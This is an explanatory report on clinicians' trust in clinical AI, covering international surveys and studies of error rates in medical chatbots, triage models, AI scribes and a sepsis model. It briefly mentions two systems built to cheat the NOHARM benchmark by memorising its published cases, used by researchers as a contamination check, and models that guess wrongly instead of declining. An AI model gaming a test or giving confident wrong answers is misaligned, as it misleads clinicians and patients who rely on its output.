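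Trust and use might also go together partly because AI training, or the enthusiasm that leads people to seek it out, increases both. Among 756 professionals in *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, those with prior AI training had about three times the odds of regular use and nearly six times the odds of high trust in AI for diagnosis.

Records of actual use would be stronger evidence than self-reports, but few studies combine them with questions about trust. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* analysed 106,942 questions that 989 physicians asked a language model in 2023 and 2024, but did not measure how much they trusted the answers. A review of clinical AI research, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found verified measures of workflow or process in only 13 (4.7%) of the records it examined.

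The closest thing to a proper test comes from two cancer centres, also in Timișoara. Negoiță, Gindac and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, followed 96 staff for a year after the centres introduced three AI tools. One outlined organs for radiotherapy, another drafted treatment summaries, and the third checked chemotherapy prescriptions. Every participant had an account for at least one tool, and computer logs recorded each time they used one to produce something for a patient's record.

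Only 62 of the 96 used any of the tools during the year. Of the 91 who stayed to the end, 36 were regular users by then (active in at least two of the last three months). Access alone was clearly not enough to get everyone using the tools, though they were of little help in some staff's jobs. Castro (2026) argues in *AI adoption in health care stalls on trust, not resistance* that clinicians rarely refuse a new tool openly. Usage logs can reveal this quiet non-use, which a survey of whether practices have AI can miss.

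Negoiță and colleagues asked participants near the start of the study how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that the investment in AI would bring financial or efficiency gains within three years. Each additional point was associated with 54% higher odds of regular use at the end of the year, after adjustment for other differences. Average confidence rose over the year from 4.9 to 6.4 among those who became regular users and from 3.3 to 3.9 among the rest. Confidence therefore came before regular use for most regular users, but nine participants had tried a tool before answering the first questionnaire, so the order is not clear for everyone.

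Trust in accuracy may work the same way, with doubtful staff slower to start and users becoming more trusting with use. But the questionnaire covered returns on investment, and a nurse who thinks a tool is accurate may still expect it to lose money. Asking participants at the start how often they expected the tools to be wrong would have made it possible to test, using the same logs, whether doubts about accuracy predict use.

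## How concerns differ between countries and professions

Surveys find large differences between countries and professions in how much clinicians worry about AI, even though the tools they use are similar enough to compare. *Clinician of the Future 2025* (2025), a survey of 2,206 doctors and nurses in 109 countries by the scientific publisher Elsevier, found that 97% of those who used AI at work had used a general tool such as ChatGPT. Something besides the tools' error rates therefore probably affects how much clinicians worry, although the surveys measure the differences much better than they explain them.

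### Fear of errors in four European countries

The most direct comparison between countries comes from a poll by YouGov and Corti, a company that develops AI for health care. They questioned 1,794 health professionals online from 26 to 28 November 2024. According to Digital Health's *UK healthcare sector falling behind on AI adoption, study shows* (2025), fear of errors was a barrier for 62% of those in the UK, 56% in Denmark, 53% in Germany and 44% in France.

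The UK sample had 507 people, which leaves about 430 for each of the other countries if those samples were equal. With samples of that size, a gap of six or seven points between two countries could easily be due to chance. Denmark is that close to both the UK and Germany, so its exact rank is uncertain. France is 18 points below the UK and nine below Germany, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

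The mix of jobs in each sample probably doesn't explain the French result either. In the American survey by Wolters Kluwer, the share naming quality and reliability as a barrier was 11 percentage points higher among doctors than among nurses. If the same gap applied in Europe, an all-doctor British sample and an all-nurse French one would differ by only 11 points.

British professionals also had the least experience of AI. Of those polled, 73% had never used it at work, a higher share than in any of the other three countries. It is tempting to conclude that they feared errors because they didn't know the tools, but experience would need to have an enormous effect. Suppose that fear depended only on whether someone had used AI at work, and that half of French professionals had never done so. The share of non-users would then be 23 points lower in France than in the UK, and that difference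 would have to account for the whole 18-point gap in fear:

difference in fear between non-users and users = 18 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 78 points

About 83% of non-users would have to fear errors, compared with 5% of users. Surveys that compare the two groups directly have not found a gap close to this size. At the hospital in Timișoara, for example, regular users and other staff were about equally likely to be concerned about factual errors.

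In the UK, lack of knowledge was much less common than fear of errors. About 35% of professionals were unaware of how AI could apply to their work, and fewer than one in four felt comfortable with their ability to use it, compared with a European average of 31%. But Digital Health also cites July 2024 research by the Health Foundation, a think tank, in which 76% of National Health Service staff supported using AI in patient care.

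Corti released the poll when it launched its AI infrastructure for health care, and its chief executive blamed clinicians' distrust on general-purpose tools that were not built for medicine. The company therefore had a reason to draw attention to fear of errors, but no obvious reason to want a higher figure in the UK than in France. The poll's age is a bigger problem. Most British respondents were judging a technology they had never used at work, and use has grown quickly since. NHS England is rolling out Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 505,000 clinicians and support staff. The poll is good evidence that fear of errors differed between neighbouring countries in late 2024, but it can't show whether the same gaps exist now.

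### North America, Asia and Africa

Later surveys cover more of the world but measure concern about errors less directly. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 40% of clinicians considered AI tools for clinical decision support trustworthy. The figure was 20% in North America and 49% in the Asia-Pacific region, a wider gap than any in the Corti poll. North American clinicians were also less likely to think that these tools gave useful answers (36%, compared with 49% worldwide).

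Clinicians in Europe and North America were more reluctant to let AI influence treatment. Worldwide, 37% would not want to use it to help make clinical decisions, compared with 46% in Europe, 49% in North America and 53% in the UK. Similarly, 27% worldwide and 45% in the UK would not want to use it for a second opinion on complex cases.

British clinicians seem to be more cautious than others about AI in general, not only about its mistakes. *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* (2025), the press release for the report, says that the desire for tools "trained for factual accuracy" was highest in the UK, at 81%, followed by the United States at 75%. But the answer that clinicians chose covered "factual accuracy, morality and safety", so some may have chosen it for reasons other than accuracy. The same share of British clinicians (81%, compared with 65% worldwide) said that keeping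 patient data confidential would increase their trust.

*AI in practice* (2026) reports a survey of 2,011 doctors, nurses and physician assistants in ten countries, conducted between February and April 2026 by Philips, a medical equipment maker. Of these, 66% had strong concerns about AI tools making errors, 60% about the lack of transparency in how tools reach recommendations, and 58% about inconsistent performance across clinical settings, while 60% were not concerned about losing their job to AI. These figures are averages for all ten countries, so they don't show how concerns differ between them.

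Philips gives national figures for how many professionals use their own AI tools when those at work don't meet their needs. The table lists these figures beside results from the other two surveys.

| Country | Fear of errors is a barrier (Corti and YouGov, 2024) | Have used AI for work (Elsevier, 2025) | Turn to personal AI tools (Philips, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 62% | 34% | 56% |
| Denmark | 56% | – | – |
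| Germany | 53% | – | 50% |
| France | 44% | – | 60% |
| United States | – | 36% | 72% |
| India | – | 41% | 63% |
| Japan | – | 47% | – |
| China | – | 71% | 79% |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | 83% |

The columns measure different things, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Philips surveyed about 200 people per country and reports a margin of error of 6.9 points for each, so a gap between two countries has to be about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The UK, Germany and France are too close to rank, and so are China and the United States. Saudi Arabia's lead over Germany is probably not due to chance.

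Among American clinicians, a low opinion of AI may have little effect on its use. North America had the lowest reported trust in 2025, yet 72% of American professionals used personal AI tools a year later. When Elsevier repeated its survey around the end of 2025, North America also had the highest use of AI tools designed specifically for clinical work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*.

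In Elsevier's survey, 71% of Chinese clinicians had used AI for work, but in the Chinese survey discussed earlier, only 19% of medical staff used medical AI. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because asking a general chatbot for help with a letter would count as using AI for work but presumably not as using medical AI.

The two international surveys also describe Chinese attitudes differently. Elsevier found clinicians in China more optimistic than average: 75% expected AI to help them make a diagnosis more quickly within two to three years, compared with 58% worldwide. Philips found Chinese professionals more cautious than their peers elsewhere about whether AI improves patients' outcomes, even though they used it more. Philips suggests that experience may have given them a clearer view of AI's limits, but it reports no evidence that experience changed anyone's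 mind. Experience could equally explain the optimism that Elsevier found, and testing either explanation would require following the same clinicians over time.

Health professionals in India are enthusiastic about AI but also often see it go wrong. Philips' *71% of Healthcare Professionals in India say AI has increased their capacity* (2026) reports that 85% of the 200 Indian respondents were optimistic that AI could improve patients' outcomes, close to the ten-country average of 83%. Yet 78% had needed to correct misinformation generated by AI, compared with 69% overall. Philips discusses this figure alongside patients who arrive with answers from chatbots, so it may be weak evidence about the tools clinicians use themselves. Indian respondents were also more likely to say that AI had helped them identify or prevent at least three potential medical errors in the past three months (48%, compared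 with 39% overall).

There is much less evidence from Africa. Philips included no African country, and Elsevier combines Africa with the Middle East. In that region, 76% of clinicians expected AI to save them time, compared with 60% in North America, but an average that includes wealthy Gulf states can't represent clinicians in Cameroon. The Cameroonian survey described earlier did not offer accuracy as an answer, so we can't tell whether its respondents worried about errors as much as the British did, or much less.

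### Doctors and nurses

Doctors use AI more than nurses but trust it less. For *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), Elsevier surveyed 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries and found that 57% of doctors used AI for work, compared with 41% of nurses. Nurses were more likely to call AI tools trustworthy, though only 42% did.

Elsevier's overall figure for AI use, 49%, is midway between the figures for doctors and nurses. Elsevier gave the two professions equal weight in its 2025 results and seems to have done the same in 2026. Since nurses outnumber doctors in most countries, the share of all clinicians who use AI is probably closer to the nurses' 41%.

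The table compares the professions. The first seven rows come from Elsevier's international surveys and the last four from the Wolters Kluwer survey of 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States.

| | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work (2026) | 57% | 41% |
| Consider AI decision support trustworthy (2025) | 32% | 47% |
| Think AI increases their autonomy (2026) | 37% | 46% |
| Expect AI to save them time in two to three years (2026) | 70% | 55% |
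| Rate their workplace's access to digital tools, including AI, as good (2026) | 30% | 51% |
| Rate their workplace's governance of AI as good (2026) | 27% | 51% |
| Rate their workplace's AI training as good (2026) | 18% | 46% |
| United States: name cost as a barrier (2026) | 63% | 45% |
| United States: name quality and reliability as a barrier (2026) | 52% | 41% |
| United States: name untrustworthy source data as a barrier (2026) | 48% | 36% |
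| United States: never use generative AI at work (2026) | 9% | 18% |

Nurses' trust was 47% for decision support tools in 2025 and 42% for AI tools in general in 2026, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even with identical wording, the five-point difference could have been due to chance, because only 425 nurses took part in 2025. That is about four nurses per country, too few to compare nurses between countries.

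The American figures show a similar pattern, with more doctors than nurses naming each of the three leading barriers. With samples of this size, a gap of about ten points could be due to chance, so the 11-point difference on reliability is only just large enough to be convincing. The 18-point difference on cost is much less likely to be due to chance.

However, quality and reliability made up a similar share of the barriers that doctors and nurses mentioned, at 32% for doctors and 34% for nurses. The other two barriers also had almost the same shares in both professions. Doctors mentioned the three barriers more often overall, 163 times per 100 doctors compared with 122 times per 100 nurses. They seem to see more obstacles of every kind than nurses do.

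Doctors ask for more proof than nurses do. Wolters Kluwer found that 72% of doctors wanted to see citations and sources within their workflow, compared with 59% of nurses. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 68% of doctors and 53% of nurses said regular review of a tool's output by independent experts would increase their trust in it. 70% of doctors and 60% of nurses said the same about training the tool on high-quality, peer-reviewed material.

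Part of the trust gap could come from where respondents worked. Trust is higher in Asia, so if a larger share of Elsevier's nurses than doctors worked there, nurses would seem more trusting even if the two professions agreed in every region. But geography could explain the whole gap only if the two professions were distributed very differently. For example, if everyone worked either in North America, where 20% of both professions trusted AI, or in the Asia-Pacific region, where 49% of both did, 93% of nurses but only 41% of doctors would have to work in the Asia-Pacific region to produce the reported averages. Elsevier also weighted its results by geography, which makes such an imbalance less likely.

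A more plausible explanation is that the nurses in these surveys were more optimistic in general. In 2025, 62% of nurses expected equitable health care within two to three years, compared with 39% of doctors. That 23-point gap has no direct connection to AI, yet it is larger than the 15-point gap in trust. In 2026, 71% of nurses thought they had enough time with patients, compared with 60% of doctors. Part of the difference in trust may therefore reflect how the two groups answer surveys or feel about their work, rather than their experience with AI tools.

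Optimism can't explain every difference, because nurses were less likely than doctors to expect AI to save them time. In *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), Elsevier suggests that this is probably because developers have made few AI tools for nurses, or because nurses see little benefit from existing tools in their current role. Elsevier tests neither explanation, and it has a commercial interest in the first because it sells decision support to health professionals.

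Doctors and nurses also use AI for different tasks. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors used clinical tools mainly for clinical decisions and second opinions on complex cases, while nurses used them mainly for patient monitoring and decisions about patient care. Nurses used general chatbots most often to improve their own skills and educate patients. A doctor who asks for a second opinion on a difficult case is more likely to get a questionable answer than a nurse who asks for a plain explanation of asthma. The two could therefore judge the same chatbot fairly and still differ in how much its reliability concerns them, because they encounter errors at different rates.

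### Surgeons, pharmacists and allied health professionals

The evidence for comparisons other than doctors with nurses is much weaker. The surgical evidence comes from small specialist groups that answered different questions. Accuracy was the top concern among the European specialists in rare birth defects, many of them surgeons, while the orthopaedic doctors discussed earlier put lack of knowledge and training first. These results don't show whether surgeons worry more than physicians, or whether the two groups really differ.

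Philips asked its respondents how comfortable they were with different kinds of AI. A quarter chose "not comfortable" or "not relevant" for surgical guidance systems, compared with 9% for diagnostic decision support. This gap may only reflect the fact that most nurses and many doctors never operate, rather than greater discomfort with surgical AI.

The Doximity survey is the best comparison between medical specialties because everyone answered the same question. Paediatricians named accuracy most often, but it was the most common concern in every specialty, which suggests that specialties differ less than countries do.

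The Elsevier, Philips and Wolters Kluwer surveys report no separate results for pharmacists or for allied health professionals such as physiotherapists and radiographers. The gap is serious for pharmacists because they are best placed to notice errors in drug interaction checks, the most common clinical use of AI in Elsevier's 2025 survey, at 30%. Radiographers' views also matter because they work with the scans that most regulated AI devices analyse. Applying the nurses' figures to pharmacists or allied health professionals would be a guess.

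### Experience and training

In 2025, clinicians tended to trust AI more in countries where more of them used it. Clinicians in Asia-Pacific, for example, were more likely than those in North America both to use AI for work and to consider it trustworthy. Familiarity with the tools may reduce concern, but clinicians who already trust AI may also be more willing to start using it. The first explanation does not fit the difference between professions well, because doctors have more experience with AI than nurses but trust it less. If experience does reduce concern, some other difference between doctors and nurses must outweigh its effect.

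Ratings of training match the gap between nurses and doctors more closely. Nurses rated their workplace's AI training much more highly than doctors did, and they trusted AI more. They may also know more about the rules. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 36% of American nurses knew of a published AI policy at their organisation, compared with 21% of doctors. However, the ratings measure satisfaction with the training, not its amount or content. People who think well of their employer would probably rate both its training and its AI tools highly.

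Elsevier's press release makes the shortage of training sound more certain than it is. It says that 68% of clinicians "report insufficient AI training". However, 18% of doctors and 46% of nurses rated the training as good, and the midpoint of those figures is 32%. The remaining 68% therefore appears to be everyone who did not rate the training as good, including anyone who had no strong opinion.

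Differences in training are too small to account for British caution. Perry reports in *Philips Future Health Index 2026* that 74% of UK clinicians described AI training at their organisation as inadequate, inconsistent or unavailable. The average for all ten countries was 70%, a difference well within the margin of error. The Indian figure of 45% is much lower, but it covers only "limited or inconsistent" training and apparently leaves out people who had none.

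The strongest evidence about training comes from data on individuals rather than national averages. Among the French cardiovascular professionals discussed earlier, those with AI training were much more likely to trust AI for diagnosis, although they may have trusted it before the training. Philips also found that 58% of professionals wanted help checking the accuracy of AI recommendations, more than wanted help with technical navigation (55%) or legal liability (50%). Many of them, then, ask for training partly because they doubt AI's accuracy.

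### Staff shortages and language

Staff shortages could lower concern, because overworked clinicians welcome any help, or raise it, because they have no time to check for errors. The surveys don't consistently support either effect. In the Corti poll, 64% of British professionals had experienced burnout in the past year, compared with 47% in France and 41% in Germany. Fear of errors was also highest in the UK, but it was lower in France than in Germany, despite France's higher burnout.

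Elsevier's 2025 results are just as mixed and show that time pressure alone can't predict how clinicians in a country will feel about AI. In China, where clinicians used AI most, 79% thought they had enough time to provide good care, compared with 64% worldwide. Clinicians in the United States and Japan both reported lacking time. The Americans used AI less than average and were less optimistic about it, while the Japanese used it about as much as average and were positive about its future.

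Language does not seem to be the main reason concerns differ between countries. If it were, English speakers would worry least, because developers train most large language models mainly on English text and the models might make more mistakes in other languages. But the UK had the highest fear of errors in the Corti poll, and North America had lower trust than the Asia-Pacific region. Language may still affect how many errors clinicians see, and the Amsterdam scribe's garbled drug name may be an example, but something else must be strong enough to hide its effect on these averages.

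Clinicians in some countries may worry more because their patients are missing from the training data, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Lack of local data clearly matters to some clinicians, since doubt about AI's performance on their own patients was the top barrier for the Welsh professionals. But none of the three international surveys measured both how well the tools perform on each country's patients and how much its clinicians worry, so the explanation remains conjecture.

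### Influence and responsibility

In the 2026 Elsevier survey, 41% of nurses thought their views were rarely or never adequately represented in decisions. The press release describes these as decisions about AI, but *Clinician of the Future 2026* and its edition for nurses present the finding as part of nurses' broader experience of work, and Elsevier's main summary refers to "organizational decision-making", so the result is weak evidence about who chooses AI tools. Among doctors, 19% thought nurses' views were not represented. Fierce Healthcare mistakenly reports this as the share of doctors who felt their own views were not represented, which makes doctors appear to have far more say than nurses.

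Nurses trust AI more than doctors do, even though they are more often left out of its development, so being left out doesn't seem to cause distrust. Being included doesn't guarantee satisfaction either. According to 24x7, a trade publication, 69% of professionals in the previous year's Philips survey were involved in developing AI and digital technology, but only 38% believed the tools met real-world needs.

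Health care leaders view AI more favorably than other professionals do. In 2026, Philips found that 44% of leaders said AI had helped them identify or prevent at least three potential errors in three months, compared with 34% of other professionals. Its definition of leaders includes people who make the final decisions about technology spending. Leaders may think well of AI because they helped choose it, don't want to admit to a bad purchase, or work in places with better tools.

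Responsibility for the final decision probably best explains the gap between professions, but this is an inference, because neither Elsevier nor Wolters Kluwer measured how much responsibility each respondent carried. Doctors usually make the diagnosis and sign the prescription, so they have more reason to demand proof that a tool's advice on either is reliable. They are also the group that wants more citations and expert review. But nurses answer for serious decisions too, such as whether to give a drug or call for help when a patient deteriorates. Comparing doctors with nurses who do and don't prescribe would help to test the explanation. If prescribing nurses doubted the same AI advice as much as doctors did, and other nurses doubted it less, responsibility would be a better explanation than training or general optimism.

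Responsibility does less to explain differences between countries. The previous year's Philips survey covered 16 countries, and more than 75% of professionals were unclear about who is liable for errors caused by AI. Uncertainty that widespread could cause concern almost everywhere, but it can't explain why fear of errors was so much more common in the UK than in France unless British professionals were also much less certain about the law. The Corti results don't show whether they were.

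## How often clinical AI tools make mistakes

Clinicians have good reason to doubt the accuracy of clinical AI tools, since researchers have found mistakes in every kind they have tested. Error rates vary widely. In studies published in 2026, the best tool for medical questions gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 3% of difficult cases, doctors found a potentially dangerous error in about 5% of an AI scribe's draft notes, and at least 74% of a sepsis model's alerts were false. These figures measure different things, and doctors working without AI do no better on some of the same tasks.

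### How NOHARM measures harmful advice

The most detailed test of advice from language models is NOHARM, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that Wu and colleagues built from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In these consultations, a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the chart. The researchers chose 100 of 4,356 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists had to approve every case, and they first made small changes to 61% of them, such as adding missing information or another acceptable test.

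The researchers then listed things a doctor might do in each case. They asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions and merged similar ones, which left 4,249 options, such as ordering a blood test or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians independently rated each option from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | What the physicians thought | What counts as an error |
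|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out (omission) |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it (commission) |

Errors are more severe the further an action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Leaving out an action rated 7 or recommending one rated 3 is a mild error, while leaving out one rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is severe. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. The physicians' ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the options they considered appropriate or inappropriate.

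Language models grade each answer by identifying the actions in it and matching them to the list. They agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the graders found no errors in it. The answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was to continue treatment with extra medication and a slower infusion.

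### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The July 2026 version of the study covers 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. In an earlier version, which covered 28 language models and had no separate results for clinical tools, the worst model's rate was 22.6%.

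The worst model's error rate is a poor guide to the error rates of the tools doctors use. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports rates of 2.9% to 5.4% for the four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health. AMBOSS's tool, LiSA, had the lowest rate, as the company announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026), but the differences between the four tools were small enough to be due to chance.

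| Source of advice | Cases with potential for severe harm | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Best clinical tool | 2.9% | 1 in 34 |
| Worst clinical tool | 5.4% | 1 in 19 |
| Best general model | 8.9% | 1 in 11 |
| Worst general model | 24.6% | 1 in 4 |
| No action at all | 37% | 1 in 3 |

The last row is the researchers' baseline, a doctor who does nothing. In 37% of the cases, doing nothing would leave out something that all three physicians considered essential. Compared with this baseline, the best clinical tool reduced the potential for severe harm by 92%, and the worst general model reduced it by a third.

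These rates do not measure actual harm to patients. The cases were hard enough that a primary care doctor had sent them to a specialist, so ordinary questions should produce fewer dangerous answers. An incomplete answer harms a patient only if the doctor fails to supply what is missing. Measuring how often that happens requires studies of real patients, such as a trial in Kenyan clinics.

The marking was also strict, as markers often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Most of the severe errors were omissions. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The researchers found that excluding any one type of action, including counselling, made little difference to how the models ranked, but the rates themselves might still have changed.

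Generalist doctors did worse on these cases than many of the AI systems. In a randomised trial within the study, 101 American generalists wrote plans for some of the cases, and those who had AI to help them did better than those who did not but still scored below many systems working alone. The score combines precision and recall, the two measures defined earlier:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

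A plan with 95% precision and 50% recall, meaning that its advice is mostly correct but half of what it should include is missing, scores about 66%. Severe errors also counted 24 times as much as mild ones. LiSA scored 86% on this measure.

The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because these were questions that generalists had sent to specialists. It is good evidence that an AI tool can give more complete advice than a generalist working alone, but it can't show how AI compares with the specialist who would normally reply, because specialists helped set the reference standard. Similarly, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists trials in which leading models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected tasks, but notes that most relied on simulated cases.

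### Whether medical tools make fewer mistakes than general chatbots

NOHARM favoured the clinical tools, but an NYU Langone Health study published a month earlier in *Nature Medicine* found that general models did better. The researchers tested OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and three general models on 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 questions based on conversations and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked in their work. The general models, which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, beat both clinical tools on all three sets.

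OpenEvidence objected that the general models could have learned the answers to the first two sets, which were public. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't apply to the 100 questions from NYU doctors. The company objected that the researchers had not explained how they chose those questions and that NYU was developing its own model.

Within weeks, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, published a third comparison. Physicians rated OpenEvidence's answers to more than 600 questions higher than those of three general models on accuracy and four other measures. OpenEvidence had approached the researchers and supplied the questions, which came from its own users.

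The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Palmer reports that the NYU doctors' questions tended to be short, while those in the San Francisco study were far longer. In NOHARM, general models reached their best scores only when instructed to be thorough, while the clinical tools didn't need that instruction. A doctor who asks a general chatbot a question without such instructions may therefore get a less complete answer than the same model could have given.

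Of the three, NOHARM is the most convincing on whether models had already seen the answers. It published 30% of its cases, kept the rest private, and included two systems built to cheat by learning the published cases. Both were nearly perfect on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the tested models showed this pattern. But NOHARM covers only one kind of question and did not test UpToDate's tool. A hospital would have good reason to prefer a clinical tool to a general model for advice on complicated patients, but much less reason to assume the clinical tool is better at everything.

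### Results for newer models

NOHARM's July version tested general models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to Phull's *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026). Companies have released several models since, and *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico, covers some of them. However, it tests a narrower skill, which is recognising which patients need more than routine care.

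Each model receives a summary of a synthetic patient's age, sex, symptoms and history. It can't ask questions or see examination findings or test results. It lists possible diagnoses and can flag one as serious. Flagging nothing for a patient who needs urgent tests or referral is a miss, and flagging a diagnosis for a patient who needs only routine care is an over-escalation. The test used 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones.

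| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases over-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The first five models scored highest overall, and their scores were too close to identify a winner. GPT-5.2, which Cortico included to measure progress, didn't miss more of the serious cases than they did, but it raised many more false alarms, so recent progress on this test has mostly meant fewer false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, rarely raised a false alarm but missed about half of the serious cases.

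A false-alarm rate of 28% would still be a nuisance. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic had a serious problem. A model that missed 2% of them would flag 49, but it would also wrongly flag 266 of the other 950, so only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. Cortico compares this with the alerts in hospital record systems, which it says have worn down clinicians' trust for years.

Cortico did not give doctors the same test. Its closest substitute for a human benchmark is a pair of error limits taken from triage research. These allow about 5% of serious cases to be sent to a lower level of care than they need, and about 35% of other cases to a higher level. The leading models are within both limits, but the limits are error rates that people tolerate, not measures of how well clinicians perform.

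The benchmark's history also shows why error rates should not be taken at face value. Clinicians who reviewed answers to an earlier version noticed that many of those marked wrong looked reasonable. Cortico then checked 156 supposed misses against a new reference based on medical literature. By that standard, only 89 were unsafe, and the other 43% were arguably mistakes in the answer key. Cortico has since rewritten its rules, but AI systems wrote the new reference too, including some of the models in the ranking, and a check by clinicians is still under way.

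Leading general models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured this in autumn 2026 with a set of factual questions that is not a medical test. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, it calculated the share that the model answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a share of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

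These percentages are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. For example, a hypothetical model that answered 80% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 12% of all questions. One that answered only 60% correctly but gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest would be wrong on about 4%. A doctor using the second model would get fewer correct answers, but also only about a third as many false ones. This test doesn't show whether the same differences would appear with clinical questions.

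### Errors in AI scribes' notes

The best evidence on how serious AI scribes' errors are comes from a trial at the University of California, Davis (Taylor et al.). Doctors checked 356 of the notes that a scribe drafted for them in July and August 2024. The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the notes. They found an omission in 18%, a hallucination in 11.5% and real information in the wrong place in 9.3%.

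Most of the errors were minor, such as a mention of the patient's ability to use a computer. But 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor rated four or five out of five for potential harm. One left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed, and another wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the rate was the same across all 7,545 notes that the scribe drafted during the two-month trial, about 400 contained a potentially dangerous error before the doctor edited them.

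*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 31 of 44 notes (70%) drafted by two commercial AI scribes, with an average of 2.9 errors per note. Junior doctors and researchers acted out scripts based on 11 real appointments while the scribes listened, and the doctors then checked the drafts for mistakes.

The two studies assessed notes differently, so the difference between 70% in the simulation and the 32% of Davis notes with any concern does not necessarily mean that the Davis scribe was better. Busy doctors at Davis took a median of 38 seconds to record their assessment of a note and answered only whether each type of error was present. The junior doctors in the simulation listed every error they could find. One example was a note that did not specify which ear the doctor had examined. Biro and colleagues did not rate severity,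 so their figure can't show how many of the errors mattered.

The two AI scribes made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix of errors differed. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% of the first's errors and a quarter of the second's. A doctor who switched products would have to learn to look for different mistakes.

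*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also found omissions in all six products it tested, but no errors in names or numbers. At the Amsterdam hospital, however, Meijer and de Jong found that the scribe had turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". They described its record on medication as sometimes perfect and sometimes plainly wrong.

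Doctors' own notes contain errors too, and two studies that compared them with AI notes reached opposite conclusions. In the first, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. UW Medicine reports that 30 raters then scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases and on every aspect of quality, including accuracy. The widest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Both groups worked from the same recordings, some of which were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and in one both people wore masks.

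*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from real outpatient appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67), but the AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94).

Working conditions might explain the conflict. The veterans' clinicians only had to listen and write, while those in the outpatient study were also caring for the patient. An AI scribe could well write a worse note than a person who gives the task their full attention, but a better one than a doctor at the end of a busy clinic. This is a guess, since there were only 18 pairs of notes, but it fits other evidence that people leave things out under pressure. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient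 Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in intensive care documentation without AI.

### False alarms and missed cases of sepsis

The original Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a clinical AI tool performing worse in independent testing than its maker had reported. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

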